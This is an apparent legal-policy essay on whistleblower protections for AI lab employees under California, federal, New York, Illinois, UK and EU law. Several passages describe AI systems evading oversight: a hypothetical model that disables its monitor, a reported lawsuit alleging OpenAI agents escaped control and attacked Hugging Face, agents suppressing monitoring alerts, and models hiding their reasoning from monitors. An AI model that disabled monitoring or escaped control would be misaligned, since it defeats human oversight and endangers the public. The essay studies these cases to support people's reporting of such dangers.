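Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for the change. SB 53 never protected anyone for giving secrets to a newspaper, and a contractor who writes to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does the same. Gandhi's worry about numbers is more reasonable, because a small office could receive more weak complaints than it can handle. But the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with careless reports, and labs often use contractors to test their models for weaknesses, so excluding contractors leaves out some of the people most likely to find a real problem.

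### Labor Code 1102.5 and suspected violations of law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry and job. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. She may also give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry.

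The section applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. California's legislature has thus avoided the duty-speech problem in this statute, even though the state's courts follow *Garcetti* on the constitution. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub owner fired a bartender who had complained to him about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that her complaint counted as a disclosure even if he already knew about the violation. A lab therefore can't defeat a claim by showing that the employee told managers nothing new.

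What section 1102.5 lacks is protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 made this less of a problem by giving labs more laws to break. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, any employee may now report that:

- a frontier developer has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- a frontier developer failed to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
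- a large developer has not followed its own safety framework.

So an engineer who isn't a covered employee can't rely on SB 53 if he tells the attorney general that a model is dangerous, but he can rely on section 1102.5 if he reports that the lab told the public the model was safer than its tests showed. He could also report this to the Office of Emergency Services, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. Neither law protects contractors, although the institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one lab on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee.

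The attorney general also runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers, which SB 53 allows covered employees to use. The institute's criticism that California requires no confidentiality or anonymity when employees report to the state is true of an ordinary letter but only partly true of the hotline. Officials must keep the names of the caller and her employer confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. After that, she has less assurance, and the office must refer the call to whichever authority seems appropriate, so she may not know who will read her report.

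### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

Securities law protects employees who report that a company is deceiving investors. It wasn't designed for AI safety, but labs raise money by making claims about their products, and some of those claims concern safety.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies with publicly traded securities and the subsidiaries included in their accounts. It forbids them to punish an employee for reporting conduct she reasonably believes is fraud against shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. She may report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and she can go to court if the department takes too long. She can win back her job and lost pay.

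The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added larger rewards for whistleblowers, who receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue directly in federal court for double her lost pay. The Act also covers private companies, because they too can defraud investors.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, alleged that it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

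The decision follows the wording of the statute, but the result is awkward because Dodd-Frank does not protect employees while they try to solve the problem internally. Most recipients of SEC awards tried that first. An employee who wants the law's protection is safer writing to the SEC before she tells her manager, or at the same time.

The SEC also restricts the contracts that companies may use. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid a $225,000 penalty over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI employees who complained to the SEC in 2024 alleged a similar waiver. The SEC can enforce the rule, but the rule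 doesn't give employees a right to sue.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 already applied to the company, so the listing changed less for staff who write to the SEC than for those who speak to a manager. Sarbanes-Oxley now protects Anthropic employees who tell a supervisor or Congress that the company is misleading its shareholders. OpenAI's staff must wait for this protection because their company does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Google and Meta employees in the United States have had it for years. American courts have generally not extended it to people who work abroad, which is a problem for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

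The listing also requires Anthropic to regularly publish formal statements about its business and risks. Suppose a listed lab told investors it could reliably monitor its models during training, and the researcher knew that one of the models could switch the monitor off. She might reasonably believe that the lab was misleading shareholders about something important to them. Her report would then concern a false statement, so she would not need to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

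Reporting under securities law won't work for every safety concern. Company lawyers tend to write long, general warnings about everything that might go wrong, and a lab that has warned investors its models may behave unpredictably can say it misled nobody. A danger to the public may also be too remote to affect the share price. If the lab has described the danger accurately, securities law won't help an employee who thinks the lab should stop anyway.

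Employees of a newly listed lab may have a financial reason to keep quiet. The Tech Portal reports that most existing Anthropic shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, although staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If an employee's warning became public during that time, most of her savings might lose value before she could sell.

### When a lab works for the federal government

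Two federal statutes protect people who work for government contractors, grant recipients and their subcontractors. 41 U.S.C. 4712 applies to contracts and grants from most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to those from the Defense Department and NASA.

These laws could be unusually useful for AI safety because they cover danger as well as illegality. An employee may report what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may also report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal money, or an abuse of authority or violation of law related to a federal contract. Neither statute requires the danger to meet a threshold such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

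Neither statute expressly requires that the researcher work on the government contract or that the danger arise from it. A lab would probably argue that Congress can't have meant to cover a training run unrelated to the government's purchase, and a court might agree. Her claim would be much safer if an agency planned to use the model that disabled its monitor.

She may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract, a law enforcement agency, a court or a grand jury. Inside the company, she is protected only if she tells someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer clearly qualifies, but her immediate manager may not, so the memo she has already written might not be protected.

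If the lab punishes her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The head of the agency can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. If the agency refuses or takes more than 210 days, she can sue in federal court. She can't waive these rights in a contract with the lab. The statutes have exceptions for intelligence work, however, and don't authorise her to reveal classified information to someone who isn't cleared to receive it.

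It isn't always obvious whether a lab is a contractor. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. OpenAI's agreement, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement the department uses for prototypes instead of an ordinary procurement contract. The statute refers to contracts and grants, so a lab could claim that such an agreement doesn't count. The agreement was with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, so a researcher employed elsewhere in the group might also have to show that the law covers her.

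Even a clear contract can end, and employees may then have less protection for later reports. This may have happened to Anthropic's staff when the Pentagon cut off the company in 2026, though neither side is likely to have had it in mind.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. The contractor statutes could therefore matter most to staff on government projects, whom SB 53 may not protect.

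### Trade secrets

A lab could also sue an employee for revealing trade secrets. Since 2016 a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has shielded people from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must disclose it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who sues over retaliation may also use the secret in court if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record.

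Employers must include notice of this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice can still sue but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received it.

An employee with a good claim to immunity may still have to pay to defend a lawsuit before she can use it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because nobody had yet established what he had taken or why. It also ordered him to return the documents.

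The immunity also fits SB 53 poorly, because it requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 lets the researcher tell California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger even if it is lawful, and bars the lab from retaliating. But if she handed over the lab's training code to support her claim, the federal immunity might not apply. She would be safer describing the result, saying where the evidence is, and letting the attorney general demand it.

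### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue those that don't. Employees' protection against retaliation will come from section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report an activity they reasonably believe violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI points out that serious harm to a single person can be enough.

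An employee in New York must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She may skip this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't fix it. The researcher could truthfully say she believes this, because her managers have read her memo and continued the run. She would probably have a stronger claim in her lab's New York office than she has in California.

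Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who tell a government agency or a superior about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable belief because it mainly requires honesty. An AI lab employee in Illinois therefore doesn't need a special AI statute to be protected when she reports a dangerous model, although she still has to show that the danger is specific.

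On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also urged people who knew of dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development to come forward (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office opened a confidential online portal for them. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warned companies to expect internal concerns, well-founded or not, to reach her. People outside New York can use the portal, but the state's employment law won't necessarily protect them. A Californian who uses it would have to look to section 1102.5, which covers reports of suspected violations to a government agency.

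### Whether officials can act on a report

This protection does little for the public if the official who receives a warning can't understand it or act on it. In a survey by AIWI, every respondent from the leading labs was either "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch, who report the result, don't say how many people responded, and Koch founded AIWI. Still, the respondents' doubts are understandable, because an attorney general's office is staffed mostly by lawyers, who would need to judge whether a researcher's test was sound.

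California has begun to build this expertise. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No statute requires the programme, so a successor with other priorities could let it lapse. A bill that would have required a permanent team of legal and technical staff stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025). Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders who can't find an expert authority at home may turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has its own reporting channel.

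SB 53 protects a researcher who warns the government, but the officials who receive the warning may also lack the legal power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks the transparency rules, but this does not include the power to stop a training run.

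California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether older laws can fill this gap. He sued in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

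The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small sum for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. But it also wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

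The nuisance claim bears directly on the institute's objection because, if a court accepts it, an attorney general could act against dangerous testing even where a lab had followed every rule written for AI. An employee might then argue that section 1102.5 covers reports of such testing, since the testing would be a suspected violation of law. No court has ruled on either argument, and judges may be reluctant to supervise AI research through a doctrine developed for problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads.

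The suit also tests the claim that officials can compel evidence. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

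OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published.

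If the allegations are true, a regulator may not learn what happened inside a lab from a subpoena alone, at least not quickly. A court can enforce a subpoena, but a company with good lawyers can argue for months about what it covers. If OpenAI is right, the dispute may be an ordinary disagreement over how much an investigator needs. In either case, an insider could help by telling officials which incidents and documents to ask about.

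The complaint also makes the researcher's finding look less hypothetical. According to the Associated Press, it cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A state law office now treats that kind of behaviour as evidence of danger to the public. This would help her argue that her belief was reasonable, though it doesn't prove that one test result meets SB 53's threshold.

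From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report on the SB 53 reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will contain only anonymous, combined information, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. This is a sensible precaution, but if few employees report, the office may have little it can safely publish. The law doesn't require the office to state what it did in response, so readers may learn whether lab staff are willing to approach the government, but not whether reporting did any good.

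Bonta's office has asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to contact it. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who responded could rely on SB 53 if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's testing posed a catastrophic danger. Her colleagues in other departments would be protected only if they suspected a violation of law. Neither California statute would protect a contractor who had watched the same agents escape, or an outside evaluator who had warned that they might.

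## The case for protecting warnings to the public

When a lab has rejected a warning and no official can or will act on it, employees can still take it to the public, as can the contractors and outside evaluators whom California's AI law does not cover. American whistleblower statutes give them almost no protection for going public, and some current and former lab staff want this to change.

Supporters of protecting public warnings argue that voters and legislators have to decide what labs may build, and can't decide well if only the labs know what the models do. They also argue that publicity can move companies and officials who would otherwise ignore a complaint. OpenAI, for example, kept its exit agreements in place until a reporter wrote about them, then backed down within a week.

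### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on June 4, 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab who signed by name.

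The signatories argued that labs know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Confidentiality agreements left staff free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked labs to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
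2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

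The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, defines trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. A company's confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. By his account, the third principle would let employees disclose confidential information other than trade secrets when it relates to a risk. The fourth could cover even trade secrets,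 but only as a last resort.

This standard would allow the safety researcher to tell a journalist that her managers had read her memo and continued the training run. Her lab would regard that as confidential, but a rival could not use it to build anything.

Saunders also gives an example of good conduct, in which an employee reports a concern through an anonymous process that promises an answer within 30 days. When no answer comes, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. In his example of bad conduct, an employee never tries the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

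Labs and legislators have set up some of the reporting channels the signatories wanted. California now requires large developers to run anonymous internal channels, and its attorney general takes reports from lab staff. But the state does not require labs to give employees access to an independent expert body, so under the letter's test, staff may still go public. OpenAI evidently disagrees, since its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

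The letter leaves open who decides whether a process has failed. Silence after 30 days is an easy case, but the researcher's case is harder because her managers did answer her and may have been right. If employees decide, they can call any unwelcome answer a failure, and a company will rarely admit that its own process failed. A statute can let a judge decide, but the employee then has to speak out before she knows how the judge will rule.

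### Leaks, false alarms and lost trust

The most obvious objection is that an employee who goes to a newspaper cannot choose her readers, who will include rival labs and foreign intelligence services. Some technical details are also dangerous in themselves. If the researcher published the exact steps by which the model disabled its monitor, other people could try them on other systems, and future models might learn them from the text.

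She can avoid most of this by describing the risk without the method. It would be enough to say that a model in training can switch off its monitoring software and that the lab has not stopped the run. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI gave a warning of roughly this kind in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Readers learned what insiders feared without being told how to reproduce the behavior.

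In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

But a warning without details is hard to check. Outsiders can't tell whether a model concealed its reasoning once in an artificial test or does so every day. A careful journalist can partly solve this by interviewing many people and reading documents without publishing them. That is a reason for an employee to talk to a reporter rather than post on social media, although an employee who shows a reporter an internal document has probably already broken a confidentiality agreement.

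Confidentiality also makes mistaken alarms harder to correct. The school board in *Pickering* could have answered its critic with figures from the public record. A lab that wants to refute a claim about an unreleased model may have to publish results it would rather keep secret, and it may lose customers over a false claim in the meantime. But a lab can also use confidentiality to avoid answering an accurate claim. Requiring a reasonable belief and an earlier internal report would stop many careless warnings without giving the lab a veto.

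Public disclosure can also damage trust inside a lab. Managers who fear leaks may show test results to fewer people, so fewer people can notice a danger. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whoever is right about the facts, both effects are plausible. Each can also worsen the other, because staff who distrust internal channels are more likely to leak and leaks lead to tighter controls.

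These objections support limiting public disclosure more than banning it. Britain and the European Union have both written such limits into law.

### Britain's rising conditions

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who tell almost anyone about wrongdoing, but it requires more of them as the audience widens. The worker must always disclose facts, not just a general accusation. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. A danger counts even if it is lawful or has not yet arisen.

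The further conditions depend on whom she tells:

| Audience | What else she needs |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing |
| A "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body on a government list | A reasonable belief that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true |
| The press or anyone else | A reasonable belief that her information and allegations are substantially true, no motive of personal gain, one of three justifications for going outside, and a disclosure that was reasonable in all the circumstances |
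| The press or anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | The same, but without the three justifications |

The three justifications for going to the press resemble the letter's idea of a failed process. The first is that the worker has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. The second is that she reasonably believes her employer will punish her for reporting to either of them. The third is that no prescribed person covers the matter and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

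An employment tribunal then decides whether going to the press was reasonable. It considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer had done about any earlier report. It also considers whether she followed the company's procedure and whether she made her employer break a duty of confidence to someone else.

Suppose the researcher works in her lab's London office. Her memo counts as a disclosure to her employer, even if writing it was part of her job, because the Act has no rule excluding such speech. If she later gives the same information to a newspaper, she can rely on the first justification because she has already raised it with her employer. She can easily show that she believed her test result was substantially true, because she has the logs. It would be harder to prove that going to the press was reasonable when her managers had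 considered the finding and disagreed with her about its seriousness. She would have a better chance if she went to a serious newspaper, left out the technical method and took no payment.

The Act requires that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered, which could be a problem for predictions about AI. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about a suspected breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An employee who puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten could still argue that she meets this test, because only the danger has to be likely, not the harm, and a one-in-ten chance of being killed already endangers people. That seems the better reading, but no leading case has applied it to AI.

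The middle tier of British whistleblowing law, which covers reports to outside bodies on a government list, works less well for an employee who finds that a model evades monitoring. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers that arise from work and the Information Commissioner with personal data, and neither clearly covers her finding. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that another listed body covers. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge her finding, but it is not a regulator. Unless the government adds it to the list, a tribunal would apply the same strict conditions to a report made there as to one made to a newspaper.

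If an employee qualifies for protection, dismissing her for the disclosure is automatically unfair from her first day at work, and the law sets no cap on compensation. A contract can't take these rights away, so her confidentiality agreement would not prevent the disclosure.

### The EU directive and the AI Office

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and volunteers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. People may also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to.

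The directive provides for reports to three audiences:

1. **Internal reports.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
2. **External reports.** A person may go to a public authority without telling the company first. The authority also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
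3. **Public disclosure.** A person may go to the press if she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may go there directly if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority may be colluding with the company.

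The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts encrypted and anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can use its inbox to ask the sender questions. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority. People who used the tool before August 2026 could not rely on the directive for a breach of the AI Act alone, but they might have qualified if the facts also involved an area the directive already covered, such as product safety.

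The AI Office could do more with the researcher's finding than California's attorney general could. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce large-scale risks from their development or use. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw the model. The Commission's power over a training run in San Francisco is much less clear.

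If the researcher worked in her lab's Paris office, she could send her finding to the AI Office without first asking her managers to reconsider. If the AI Office did nothing in the three to six months it has to give feedback, she could speak to a newspaper. But the lab might finish the training run in that time. To go to the press at once, she would have to rely on the exception for urgent dangers. Losing control of an advanced model could cause irreversible damage, but a court might not see an imminent or manifest danger in a model that has harmed nobody and has not left the lab.

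The lab would also argue that it had broken no rule. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release, but its duties for the most capable models refer to risks from development. On this point, the researcher would need only reasonable grounds to think that the Act applied to be protected, and the reference to development gives her those grounds.

Britain therefore protects a wider range of reports, since the danger a worker reports need not be illegal. The EU makes it easier for her to report to officials, because it gives her an expert authority and lets her go there first. Neither helps much if she stays in California. She could use the AI Office's tool to send it a report, but European employment law would not normally apply if her American employer then fired her.

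### When employees speak together

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 can protect private-sector employees who speak to the press, although Congress did not design it for whistleblowers. It protects concerted activity, meaning action employees take together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employee who speaks alone can also qualify if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her.

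Labour law and the First Amendment tend to protect speech about different subjects. Sheila Myers lost her constitutional case because most of her questionnaire concerned transfers, morale and supervisors rather than matters of public concern. If she had worked for a private company, asking colleagues about those subjects would have been a good example of the concerted activity that labour law protects. The danger of AI is plainly a matter of public concern, but lab staff who speak about it have to connect it to their own jobs to be protected by labour law.

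In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant. The newsletter urged workers to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which limits union agreements, to the state constitution. It also criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that neither subject had anything to do with the plant. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers, seven to two, holding that employees may try to improve their conditions by appealing to legislators and others outside the company. But the Court warned that some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests as employees to be protected.

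The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who speak up out of concern for other people's safety. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses at a New York nursing home called a state hotline because the building was too hot for the residents. The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, held that the call was unprotected because it concerned the residents' welfare and not the nurses' own working conditions. Safety researchers who warn about a model are in much the same position. A catastrophe would kill them too, but that is equally true of people who have never worked at a lab, so the risk may not count as one of the researchers' working conditions.

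A second limit concerns disloyalty. In 1949, during a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The company fired ten technicians, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Jefferson Standard* (1953) that it could dismiss employees for a "sharp, public, disparaging attack" on its product that they had not connected to a labour dispute.

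Workers who connect a public warning to a labor dispute can still lose legal protection. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might get sandwiches made by sick employees. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were not protected. A year earlier, in *DirecTV v. NLRB*, another appeals court had protected technicians who told a television reporter that their employer had encouraged them to mislead customers, in a dispute over how it paid them. A group of lab employees who called their own company's model dangerous could not be sure which decision a court would follow.

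The Act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct other employees on the company's behalf. Many research leads probably qualify as supervisors, so some of the people who know most about a model have no protection under this law.

### The SpaceX letter and the Labor Board

A dispute at the rocket company SpaceX could have clarified how far the Act protects open letters. In June 2022, employees circulated a letter inside the company that called the public behaviour of its chief executive, Elon Musk, "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". They asked the company to distance itself from his statements and to enforce its harassment rules consistently. SpaceX fired several of the people involved. In January 2024, a regional office of the Board accused the company of illegally firing eight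 of them.

SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional because the law restricts the president's power to remove its officials. A Texas judge halted the Board's case, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that SpaceX would probably win that argument. The Board dropped its case in early 2026, after another federal agency concluded that SpaceX came under the separate labour law for railways and airlines. It never decided whether the letter was protected. SpaceX now also owns xAI and might argue that the railway and airline law covers xAI's staff too, although training a chatbot has little to do with transport.

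An employee can't take a claim under the Act to court herself. She has to file a charge with the Board within six months, and the Board's general counsel decides whether to pursue it. The Board needs three members to decide cases, and it had fewer for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox. The Senate confirmed two new members that December, but the term of the third member, David Prouty, was due to end in August 2026, which would leave the Board short again until someone replaced him. New majorities also tend to overturn their predecessors' decisions, so lab staff can't assume that rulings in favour of employees will last.

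### Which AI appeals would qualify

Current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter would have had a good, though untested, claim under labour law if their companies had retaliated, unless they were supervisors. The signatories acted together, and they asked for changes to employment contracts, secure equity and protection from punishment, which are all working conditions.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, would probably be harder to defend. Employees who signed it could easily show that they acted in concert. But how fast the industry should develop AI is a question of company strategy and public policy, and a lab would compare its critics to the nurses in *Waters of Orchard Park*. The signatories would have a better argument if they tied the pace to their own work, for example by objecting that deadlines gave safety teams too little time to finish tests they had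 to approve. They might also say that faster automation of AI research threatened their jobs.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. The coalition aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

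A campaign to make labs keep promises about testing would face the same objection as "Pacing the Frontier". A campaign for a promise not to punish people who raise concerns would be much safer, because it is about how the company treats its staff. The coalition could combine the two, but it would be wise to state the connection in everything it published, since the technicians in *Jefferson Standard* lost partly because they didn't mention their dispute in their leaflets.

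None of this would help the researcher if she spoke to a journalist on her own behalf. She might have a claim if she first persuaded colleagues to join her in asking for more time to test the model, and they made the request public together. The Act would still not give them a right to reveal trade secrets.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning before he spoke publicly. The 27-year-old British researcher had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI for about three years and then at Anthropic for four months. He had first shared his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He decided that even safety work there would make him "complicit in the race".

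On September 8, 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

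He disclosed very little about Anthropic. He had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private (*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Hindustan Times). A confidentiality agreement does not normally forbid this. If he had said the same things while still employed there, he would have had little protection as a whistleblower, because he alleged no particular breach of law and spoke to the public. Labour law would not have protected him either if he was speaking only for himself.

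Leaving did cost Coxon money. He told Mills that his Anthropic equity would have started to vest two months later, so he left without any. He kept his equity in OpenAI, though two years earlier that company might have tried to use it to keep him quiet. Coxon's sacrifice was smaller than the one Kokotajlo had expected to make, which was to lose equity he had already earned. Coxon could also probably find other work. Staff with dependants, or with visas tied to their jobs, might not be able to do the same.

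The post drew more than 115 million views in about a day, and current AI lab employees voiced similar concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, as The Irish Times reported.

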